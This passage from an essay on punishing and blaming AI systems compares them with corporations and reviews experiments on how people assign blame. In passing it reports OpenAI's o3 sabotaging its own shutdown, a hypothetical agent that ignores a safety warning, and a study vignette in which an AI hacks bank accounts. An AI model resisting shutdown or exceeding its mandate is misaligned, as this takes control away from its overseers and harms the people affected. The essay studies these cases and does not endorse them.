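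Krishnamurthi suggests that a company's members can have the experience of punishment that the company itself cannot. If a group of friends commit misdeeds through their company and a court dissolves it, each loses a part of their life that they shared as members. This account works for a small group of guilty friends, but in a large firm many of the people who feel the punishment will be innocent, and an AI system has no members to feel it.

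It is harder to find interests in an AI system than in a company. The ordering agent has the goal of keeping the shelves full, but a goal is not the same as an interest. A chess program has the goal of winning, and few people think that losing is bad for it. If the retailer takes away the ordering agent's permissions, the shelves go empty and the retailer bears the loss. An A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, would be a better candidate for having interests. It would own property, so a fine would set it back much as it would any small company.

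A model that resists being turned off, as OpenAI's o3 did when it sabotaged its own shutdown, might have an interest in surviving, or it might resist only because it can't finish its task once it is off. An assessor could check by announcing the shutdown after the task is complete. If the model resists only while it still has work to do, deleting it afterwards would not take away anything it was pursuing.

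A developer can also change an AI agent's goals. It could train an agent to seek its own deletion and then delete it without frustrating any goal the agent still had. A prison governor cannot do this to a prisoner. A sanction therefore sets back an AI agent's interests only if the developer leaves its goals unchanged.

### Whether condemnation needs a hearer

In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from other penalties because it expresses condemnation. A parking ticket may cost a driver as much as a criminal fine, but only the criminal fine condemns him. On this theory, Volkswagen's conviction publicly condemned the company for fraud.

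Buell answers that condemning a company is pointless as retribution, because the company cannot understand it, even if people associated with the company can. But condemnation can be meant for others, so the wrongdoer doesn't have to hear it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary, in his absence and sentenced him to death. He had died in Berlin the year before. The tribunal still told his victims and the world that he had committed terrible crimes, but it did not punish him, because a wrongdoer has to undergo a punishment.

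A court could likewise condemn the ordering agent for the sake of the girl who became ill and her father. This would be worth something to them only if the agent was a wrongdoer, since condemning a hurricane would be empty. If the agent was a wrongdoer, the condemnation would be true whether or not the agent read the judgment.

Feinberg also has to explain why courts should impose hardship as well as condemn wrongdoers in words. He thought that prison and other hardships had become conventional symbols of condemnation. Deleting an AI agent doesn't symbolize condemnation now, because developers routinely retire models and users routinely end sessions without blaming anyone. It might come to do so if courts ordered deletions after public hearings. Another possible reason for hardship is that verbal condemnation takes little effort, so a response that takes more effort or resources shows that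 society is serious. Deleting a copy of a model takes almost none of either, so it would show very little.

### Calling the wrongdoer to answer

The philosopher Antony Duff, in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), treats punishment as part of an exchange with the wrongdoer. The trial calls him to answer a charge. If he is guilty, the punishment should get him to face what he did and give him a way to apologize that carries more weight than words alone. He may refuse to repent, but the court has still treated him as someone who could understand why he should.

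Volkswagen took part in something like this exchange in 2017, when its general counsel entered the guilty plea on its behalf and the company accepted three years of supervision by an independent monitor. It answered the charge and had to work on what had gone wrong. Whether it could repent depends on whether repentance requires feeling. Philosophers disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about corporate guilt.

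The ordering agent can answer questions about the formula, but its answers matter little unless they give the reasons it acted on. The agent would also have to last long enough to make amends. If it spent the following months tracing the families who bought the formula and checking other products for similar dangers, that would resemble the penance Duff has in mind. Deleting the agent would end the exchange before it could do this. Duff's theory gives a different objection to retraining. He thinks punishment should try to persuade the wrongdoer but leave him free to remain unpersuaded, whereas retraining may change a model's values without persuading it of anything.

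### Deletion and retraining

The same act can be a punishment in one case and a precaution in another. A health authority may confine a man because he has an infectious disease, and a prison may confine another because he committed a robbery, but only the robber is being punished. The difference is the reason for the confinement, so an assessor can ask what the retailer would do if the facts were different.

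Suppose the supplier's warning never reached the ordering agent, but tests show the agent would have ignored it. If the retailer would retrain the agent anyway, it is repairing a fault. Now suppose the agent did ignore the warning, but an update has since removed the fault. If the retailer would still delete the agent because of what happened to the girl, the retailer is trying to punish it.

Someone who kicks a vending machine may mean to punish it, but that intention does not make the kick a punishment. On the retributive view, deleting an agent punishes it only if the deletion takes away something that mattered to the agent. An agent that starts as a new instance each morning would lose very little if the retailer deleted that day's instance an hour early. If the developer keeps the weights and memory, the deletion might be closer to a suspension. In most cases, deleting a dangerous agent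 only takes it out of use, and is neither punishment nor repair.

Retraining has a closer parallel in corporate law. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Character Theory of Corporate Punishment*, Diamantis proposes abolishing corporate fines and punishing companies by removing the structural defects that led to their crimes. He draws on character theory, which holds that punishment should instill good character. Most criminal law scholars have neglected this theory because it works badly for individuals, but he thinks its problems are less serious for companies.

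Retraining a model seems more like a repair than a punishment, even if a court orders it and condemns the agent at the same time. Even if compulsory reform can punish a company, retraining is different because a model takes no part in it and pays nothing for it. A company's own staff carry out its reforms, and the company pays for them and loses practices that may have been profitable. On Diamantis's own theory of identity, a successful reform would also end the offender and leave an innocent successor, which makes it odd to call the reform a punishment.

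### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the connection between punishment and suffering to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has correctly recognized that they want to surrender, and perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

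Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible, starting with the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, but if it chose its own targets, he did not control its choices either.

Sparrow then considers punishing the weapon itself, by docking its wages, restricting it through its programming, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people could take seriously. It would not comfort a grieving relative to hear that the weapon was "suffering" because it could no longer play chess online. We would also have to feel that we had done the weapon a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent.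 Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this condition.

Sparrow adds a principle of just war that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death. He argues that armies owe this to their enemies as a minimal form of respect, and to the relatives of the dead, who are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Since he finds nobody to hold responsible for the bombing, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

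Sparrow's inference from "we cannot punish it" to "it is not responsible" is weak. He holds that a responsible agent must be a proper target of blame, and therefore of punishment. But Bormann was still responsible for his crimes after he died and could no longer be punished. Whether the weapon is to blame depends on whether it understood that killing the soldiers was wrong and could have spared them, not on whether it can suffer. Sparrow's conclusion about today's weapons may still be right, but the comparison with child soldiers supports it better than the argument about punishment does.

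### The retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) extends the problem from war to everyday life. Danaher predicts a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody is fit for punishment. He distinguishes this from a compensation gap, which legislators could close by making manufacturers pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund.

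Danaher expects robots to cause more harm as they take over more activities, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces. He cites evidence that people who see a harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. The robot probably lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers did not intend the harm, and they were not reckless if the robot learned behavior they had no reason to expect. Large teams also build such robots, so each member may bear very little of whatever blame remains.

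A company can be to blame when no individual is, but Danaher doubts that punishing the manufacturer as a company would satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

A strict retributivist can object that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserve. Bhargava and Velasquez make a related argument against Pettit's worry about shortfalls of responsibility, saying that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility for someone to bear. Danaher accepts the retributivist's point about desert, but the gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He thinks this gap matters because people may find a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves.

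Danaher considers two ways of closing the gap. In one, legislators would make a manufacturer's senior managers answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. He warns that holding commanders responsible can go wrong, as many people think it did with the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Allies executed Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing.

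People could also punish the robot itself, much as Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. Danaher accepts that this might satisfy the desire for retribution, but only by tricking people into thinking they had found a culprit. Manufacturers might even avoid blame by designing robots to attract it.

### Resisting the wish to punish

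In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Afterwards, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires, apparently in retaliation. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame, people should control their wish for retribution.

Building on work by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, Kraaijeveld traces the wish to anger, which leads people to feel that punishing a wrongdoer is right in itself, whether or not it does any good. But anger probably evolved because punishment had useful effects, such as deterring others. People would therefore have this feeling whether or not punishment has any value apart from its effects, so the feeling is not evidence that it does. Kraaijeveld compares the wish to an implicit bias. Someone who discovers she has one may be unable to get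 rid of it at will, but she can take steps to stop it from influencing her actions.

The same anger makes people want to punish human murderers, so if this argument works, it equally undermines that desire as evidence. Retributivists would then need another defense, such as the claim that punishment respects wrongdoers as people who can answer for what they do. But one can agree with Kraaijeveld about robots without accepting his account of anger, because retributivism itself forbids punishing anyone who doesn't deserve it, and the vans near Phoenix had nothing to do with Herzberg's death.

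People can resist the wish to punish and still investigate why someone died and how to prevent similar deaths. The investigation may find that a person was at fault after all. The human operator who was supposed to be watching the road in the car that killed Herzberg, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Danaher suggests that when no one is at fault, the public may be more willing to listen to people who have always opposed retributive punishment.

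### If an AI system could suffer

If AI systems could suffer, people could punish them, but would need a justification for doing so. Sparrow accepts that such machines would be moral persons and that their destruction should then concern us as much as the deaths of human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them to war. List thinks there might be a case for giving conscious AI systems a stronger moral status, though in 2021 he considered this very hypothetical. Punishing such a system might be harder to justify than punishing a person, because its developer could often correct the fault by retraining it, which need not hurt. A retributivist would have to argue that the system deserved to suffer even when its suffering was not needed to prevent further harm. Punishing a system that was not guilty would be a grave injustice, and an operator could repeat it in a thousand copies.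 Because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, someone who tried to make a model suffer for what it did could not tell whether she was being cruel or accomplishing nothing.

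## Predicting how people will blame corporations and robots

People may want to punish an AI system even if it can't suffer and doesn't deserve punishment. Psychologists study such reactions by giving different groups of people the same short story about a harm, with one detail changed, such as who caused it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used this method to compare a human, a company and a robot. The rest of the story stayed the same, so if readers blamed the robot less, it was probably because it was a robot.

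Such experiments can show how people assign blame, but not whether they are right. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but they argue that if blaming machines became common, the practice would eventually gain moral and legal significance, because public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion can decide who loses a job or a customer, but it can't make anyone guilty, since a whole town can be wrong about a man accused of theft. The experiments are still useful to an assessor who needs to know whether the public will accept her verdict.

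### The polluted groundwater

In the story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. The story has twelve versions, which vary three details. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. The season is either dry, and many people become seriously ill, or so rainy that nobody does. Each of the 513 American participants read one version, so roughly 43 people read each.

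Stuart and Kneer expected readers to blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. On seven-point scales, readers rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in their answers each detail explained, after setting aside the effects of the others.

| Question | Whether Jarvis knew | Human, company or robot | Whether people became ill |
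|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the action? | 18.9% | 0.1% (not significant) | 1.8% |
| How much blame does Jarvis deserve? | 21.9% | 3.8% | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Did Jarvis know? | 57.4% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Did Jarvis want to pollute? | 13.2% | Not significant | Not significant |

Knowledge mattered far more than the kind of agent. Readers thought the action about equally wrong whoever did it, and they blamed the company almost exactly as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either, but the difference was not significant when the robot didn't know about the pollution and nobody became ill. On average, readers did not think any of the three wanted to pollute the water, though they were more inclined to think so if Jarvis knew about the pollution.

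If people react to the contaminated baby formula in the same way, their blame will depend heavily on whether the supplier's warning reached the ordering agent. The retailer could expect about as much blame as a human manager who had made the same decision.

Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that readers blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, since people usually blame humans more when harm results. They suggest that when harm occurs, people want a human to answer for it and so avoid putting the blame on the robot. Another possibility is that people blame in order to teach, and after a serious harm they would rather teach the humans behind the robot. The effect needs more testing before anyone relies on it, because it was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not.

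### Whether people mean that a robot "knows"

Readers who said the robot knew about the pollution may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say a car "wants" oil. To check, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Readers did not favor the more cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the human. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute real knowledge to robots.

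This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Some readers had just read that Jarvis "knows this," so they may have agreed that it knew partly because they remembered the story. Readers also rated each statement separately, so they could agree with all four without deciding which was most accurate. A forced choice can change people's answers. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, mock jurors were less likely to say that a person had caused harm "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead.

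There is better evidence that ideas about a machine's mind affect blame. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports an experiment in which people blamed an AI system more when they thought it had greater cognitive abilities. Details unrelated to its abilities may also matter. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, one researcher sometimes gave an AI system a name, age, height and hobby, and participants who saw it as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that describing an AI as able to feel increased people's moral concern for AIs more than describing it as autonomous did, whereas autonomy made AI seem more threatening. The study did not measure blame, but its results suggest that a developer's advertising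 could influence how the public reacts after an accident.

### Experiments since the spread of language models

Stuart and Kneer published their study about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so few of their readers had talked with a capable AI system. Later experiments support parts of their result. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed agents more for breaking a norm than for following one, and that this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about an AI or a human therapist whose work had a bad outcome, and the two received broadly similar blame. Neither experiment included a company, so the 2021 study's comparison between robots and companies most needs repeating.

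*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story closer to what language-model agents now do. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people rated the AI's blame from 0 to 100. The average was 47 if the user had told it to hack the accounts, and 74 if the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method. The average was no higher, at 73, if the AI had also chosen the goal.

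These ratings fit the idea that a choice belongs to whoever decided the matter. It is less clear why the ratings were no higher when the AI also chose the goal. People may have already decided that the AI was acting on its own once it chose to commit a crime, or they may have thought that a power-seeking program must have a fault that somebody else put there.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. People tended to blame the human more than they had blamed the AI for the same act. When the system was made up of a language model and a separate component that carried out the actions, people thought the acting component contributed more to the harm. An assessor would want to know which part decided to hack the accounts, but people seem to give a lot of weight to which part carried out the hack.

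### Companies that can plan but not feel

Research on how people think about companies helps explain why companies are blamed so readily. In a 2008 study, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. People found it natural to say that a company intended or believed something, but not that it was feeling joy or getting depressed.

People also say that an organization knows something when they believe that no one in it does. National Law Review's *Corporations as a Person* describes a study in which people said that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle, although they believed that no single employee knows every step. This finding is similar to List and Pettit's view that a group can hold a position that none of its members holds. It doesn't show that the view is correct, because people might use "NASA knows" as shorthand for "NASA's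 employees can build a shuttle together."

In *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014), Rai and Diermeier tested how seeing companies this way affects people's reactions to them. In four experiments, participants thought that companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. They got angry at companies that did wrong but felt little sympathy for companies that were victims. So the public would probably be furious if the retailer knowingly sold contaminated formula, but few people would feel sorry for it if a supplier cheated it. Participants' sympathy depended on how much they thought a company could feel. Senior executives saw companies as more able to feel, and so did participants who read a description of Google that made it seem more human.

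A brain-imaging study, *Are corporations people too?* (2014), found that wrongdoing by companies provoked stronger negative emotions than wrongdoing by individuals, and that the brain networks involved in judging the two were very similar. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?*, the study had 42 participants. They did not seem to require a company to be capable of feeling before they got angry at it, although philosophers disagree about whether they should have. The similar brain activity is weak evidence that people think companies have minds, since the same networks might be active whenever someone evaluates an action. But it fits well with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame companies about as much as humans.

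People may also infer a company's intentions from the harm it does. In 2003 Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable program and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally if the program harmed it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the program helped. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect. John Michael and András Szigeti found the same pattern in "The Group Knobe Effect" (2019), even when they asked about a group as a whole and not its members. An assessor should therefore be wary of treating the public's belief that a company meant to do harm as evidence of its intent.

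### Nearer to insects than to people

The psychologists Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan ran five studies of how much people see corporations as persons. According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, people considered the average corporation about as person-like as an ant.

A few words in a mission statement could raise this rating. Almost 600 people read mission statements that described companies in different ways. A company that promised to "think deeply" and solve problems creatively seemed more like a person than one whose mission relied on algorithms and automation. Promises about sustainability and the community also raised the rating compared with talk of growth and profit. In another study, people who had to argue that corporations have minds then wanted to grant them, on average, more than one additional legal right. Arguing that ants have minds had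 a similar effect on willingness to give ants rights, so the effect is not specific to corporations.

People may blame an entity harshly even when they rate it as unlike a person. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate a selection of 26 entities, including a corporation, an ant, a rock and 14 AI systems. The corporation scored low on the ability to feel pleasure and pain, high on the ability to plan and control itself, and very high on moral agency, where it ranked above every AI system and nonhuman animal. An ant can seem unlike a person because it is small and simple, and a corporation because it has no body or feelings, but only the corporation is a familiar target of lawsuits and boycotts.

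People thought the AI systems, like the corporation, were better at planning than at feeling, but the pattern was weaker for the AI systems. They rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock on pleasure and pain and about the same as a cat on moral agency. AgentGPT, an early language-model agent that splits a goal into smaller tasks, scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on planning and self-control, at about the level of a chicken. Of the AI systems, Tesla's self-driving car scored highest on moral agency, with 55 points out of 100, compared with 94 for an adult human.

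Planning ability alone doesn't explain these ratings. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, had the highest score for planning and self-control among the AI systems but one of the lowest for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have considered how much damage each system could do. Cicero only plays a game, so it can do much less harm than a self-driving car, which can kill a pedestrian.

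The way they measured moral agency could have produced this difference. They asked participants whether each entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome and how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, then averaged the two answers. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for a car to run over a child might give a high rating on the second question without blaming the car. Even a dinner plate scored 9. Participants also saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity, and many did not know some of the systems. Today's agents can do far more than AgentGPT could, so people might rate them differently.

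### Whether people want AI systems punished

The best direct evidence comes from *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which asked 3,315 Americans about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale that seems to run from 0 to 3, people's average desire to punish was 1.42 for the AI programs and robots and 2.41 for the human. They rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54. They wanted more punishment if the agent was completely autonomous than if a human was supervising it.

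On average, they doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or serve as retribution, although they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own property, and a court could not fine a machine that owned nothing.

People who more strongly expected machines to learn did not tend to want more punishment, which suggests that participants didn't simply mean "retrain" by "punish." Those who wanted more punishment tended to expect it to deter or to provide retribution. Since even many of the doubters wanted some punishment, the results support Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish robots that are not fit for it. They don't show how strong the wish is, because participants only had to choose a number on a scale and nobody in the study had actually been hurt.

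Anger at a machine can sometimes lead people to give up money to punish it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer divided a sum of money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own share to reduce the computer's, though they later recognized that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues find very little research on what the public would accept as punishment for an AI system. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if courts punish the developer and victims still want something done to the machine, or if courts delete the machine and victims don't see this as punishment.

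Companies present a similar problem because people doubt that they can suffer. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* describes a partial solution in its title. If that finding is right, Samsung was probably wise to have an executive sign its letter about the Galaxy Note 7.

### Why the findings clash

Experiments differ on whether people blame machines less than humans, equally, or more. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, people blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. In a story about racist parole decisions, people blamed an AI and a human equally. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) lists several studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents.

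The scenario probably explains some of this. Stuart and Kneer report one researcher's suggestion that people forgive human drivers because they can imagine being in the same position. Few readers have managed a potato farm, so they may have sympathized less with the human Jarvis. Driving studies also disagree with each other. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one that found less blame for the automated driver when it and a human driver had both made mistakes, and another that found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. When a scenario includes a second party who could be blamed, part of the difference may come from how people divide the blame between the two.

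Blame also depends on whether the agent acts or fails to act. Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless a human or robot diverts it toward one person. People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but blamed the human more than the robot for diverting the trolley. They may expect a robot to calculate which choice saves more lives and a human to hesitate before killing someone.

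Researchers also measure different reactions and sometimes call them all blame. *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors did. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, people saw less moral agency in an AI driver than in a human one, and the researchers think this could make people condemn the AI more strongly. If they are right, the condemnation may express a belief that nobody should have let a machine make the decision. Other studies combine blame with punishment. Ungless and colleagues describe one that asked whether an engineer should be "punished," a company "punished financially" and a self-driving car "destroyed." The answers are hard to compare because the penalties are so different.

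Small changes in wording can make a similar difference. When an AI judge in a beauty contest chose almost only light-skinned women, most people would call its action wrong, but fewer than half would say a moral violation had occurred.

Average blame ratings can also hide disagreement about whether machines can be blamed at all. In several experiments by Malle and colleagues, only 60% to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent. If a third of participants give a robot the lowest possible score because they reject the question, and the rest blame it as much as they would a human, the average will look as if everyone blames it somewhat less. The two groups would react very differently if a court convicted the robot.

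A researcher could adapt the groundwater experiment to predict how people would react to the contaminated formula. In different versions, a store manager, the retailer or a language-model agent would ignore the supplier's warning. She should ask separately about wrongness, blame and punishment, and ask what participants would want done to the manager, the retailer and the agent. She should also let participants answer that software is not the kind of thing anyone can blame.

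## Keeping the people involved answerable

People who blame the ordering agent for the contaminated formula may blame the retailer and the developer less, which is called blame dilution. It becomes scapegoating if the agent takes blame that belongs to people. But refusing to blame the agent may leave nobody answerable for a serious harm.

### What counts as a responsibility gap

List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which has three clauses.

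1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an agent can act but cannot be responsible for what it does.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. A normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

Suppose the ordering agent is not a moral agent, and everyone at the retailer and the developer took reasonable care. A store manager who ignored the supplier's warning would have been to blame, so all three clauses hold. If a flood had contaminated the formula, there would be no gap, because a flood is not an agent.

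Under the definition, harm by animals can also leave a gap. If a bear kills a hiker who took every precaution, nobody is responsible, although a person who did the same would be. Himmelreich accepts this, and List agrees that some gaps matter less than others. Hardly anyone thinks the park rangers must find a culprit, so a gap is not in itself a reason to blame anybody.

Blaming the entity would close the responsibility gap, because a responsible entity is more than a merely minimal agent. In companies, often no individual member can be blamed because, as *Responsibility Incorporated* points out, members may have excuses that the company lacks.

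Bhargava and Velasquez object to talk of responsibility gaps because a bad outcome doesn't create a fixed amount of blame to assign, but Himmelreich's definition doesn't assume that it does. It only compares what happened with a case in which a human did the same thing. Whether the difference should trouble us depends on how it arose. Nobody chose to have a bear act in a person's place, but the retailer chose to replace a manager who could answer for ignoring a warning with an agent that perhaps cannot. We therefore have a reason to examine the retailer's choice, even if we have none to blame the agent.

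### Who escapes and who pays

Pettit fears that if nobody could blame companies, people would set up companies to do harmful but profitable things, and arrange them so that each person involved had an excuse. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that these people would be to blame for creating a company for that purpose. That is true, but an investigator has to prove the purpose, and people may also drift into a convenient arrangement that none of them planned.

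Pettit adds that blaming a company gives its shareholders a reason to supervise the board. John Hasnas accepts that collective punishment works this way but thinks it unjust. A fine can lead to employees losing their jobs and customers paying higher prices, although none of them did anything wrong. Manuel Velasquez shares this concern for the innocent, but also worries that if a court punishes only the company, the people who carried out the crime may never face justice, and others in their position will have little to fear.

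Bhargava and Velasquez argue that none of these considerations applies to AI, because an AI system has no human members. They are mostly right about the worry that punishing a group harms its innocent members. If a court orders the retailer to switch off its agent, customers may find empty shelves, but no one suffers as a member of a guilty group. Punishing an A-corp would raise this worry again, since its human owners would lose money.

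They are less convincing about people who are guilty. They point out that a company's members carry out the company's act, whereas no human being carries out an AI system's act, so the only thing its builders could escape blame for is building it. But building it may be a serious wrong. If a developer knew that a model ignored safety warnings and sold it anyway, she should have to answer for that, and she may not have to if the public and the courts concentrate on the model. This danger may be greater than with companies, because shareholders who lose money over a fine have a reason to find out which managers were at fault, whereas deleting a model gives nobody such a reason.

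Pettit's argument about people hiding behind a company supports the opposite conclusion for AI. Blaming a company makes it harder for people to hide behind it, because its owners lose something when it is blamed. Blaming the ordering agent would make it easier for the retailer to hide behind the agent, because the retailer loses nothing unless it also has to pay.

### Three roles to look for

List thinks people are responsible for what a group agent does only to the extent that they played one of three roles, and he describes parallel roles for AI systems.

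| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager or representative who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion | An operator who runs the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion |
| Authorizing | A director, owner, shareholder or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
| Designing | A founder, institutional designer or policy maker | A manufacturer, software designer or policy maker |

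An assessor can use these roles as a checklist of people to question. No person enacted the decision to leave the formula on sale, because the agent made it alone at night. But whoever let the agent decide which products to withdraw had an authorizing role, and whoever told it to keep the shelves full, without mentioning safety, had a designing role. Having a role doesn't show that someone did wrong. The person who wrote the instructions, for example, may have asked for a safety rule that her boss deleted.

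*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that nobody controls an AI system as a board controls a company. A medical program that keeps learning after its programmers have lost contact with it may change in ways they can't predict, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The article argues that it would be unfair to make someone pay for all the resulting harm just so that somebody is responsible. It suggests a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI instead.

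This objection is strongest for a product its maker no longer controls. It is weaker for the ordering agent, because the retailer can read the agent's log and rewrite its instructions at any time. An insurance scheme would pay the girl's medical bills in either case, but her father would not learn from it why the formula stayed on sale.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36 and applied within a week. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

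In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity," and called it "a remarkable submission." The case became famous because Air Canada had supposedly used the phrase "separate legal entity" itself. Its actual argument was broader, since it would also have excused the airline for whatever its human staff told customers.

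List's checklist shows why the argument fails. Nobody enacted the chatbot's answer, since both sides accepted that Moffatt was not chatting with an employee. The designer is unknown, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. But Air Canada had authorized the chatbot to answer customers on its website. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

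The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, no different from a static page. That description would not fit the ordering agent well, since it compares suppliers and writes to them. But a company could still be answerable for a system that counts as an agent. Air Canada would have been answerable if a human clerk, who is plainly an agent, had given Moffatt the same advice.

### California's rule on autonomy as a defense

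California has since passed a law, AB 316, that bars one version of this argument. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The ban is narrow, so defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. These exceptions address an objection from the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that the bill would keep out any evidence about an AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answered that defendants could still present relevant evidence. *AB 316*, a later Senate analysis, records that amendments in September 2025 clarified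 the point. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI system, so the law does more to block a future argument than to change the results of existing cases.

Suppose the sick girl's father sues the retailer for negligence in California. The retailer can't defend itself by saying the agent decided on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore a safety warning, or that the supplier was at fault for contaminating the formula. The father still has to prove his case, so if everyone was careful, he may lose, and the responsibility gap will remain.

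The reference to another "entity" could become important if legislators create A-corps. A retailer that hired one to run its ordering could presumably blame the A-corp, just as it can now blame a supplier. The father's compensation might then depend on how much money the A-corp had.

### How people divide blame

The public can still blame a company's AI system even if the law stops the company from doing so in court. Several experiments have let people blame more than one party, and their results seem to conflict.

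In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested whether people who see a mind in an AI system blame the humans less. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI, participants gave the AI about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

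In the third study, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some were also told that the AI was called Tony, made intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They blamed the AI more than the other participants did and the company less, though both differences were only just significant on a lenient test.

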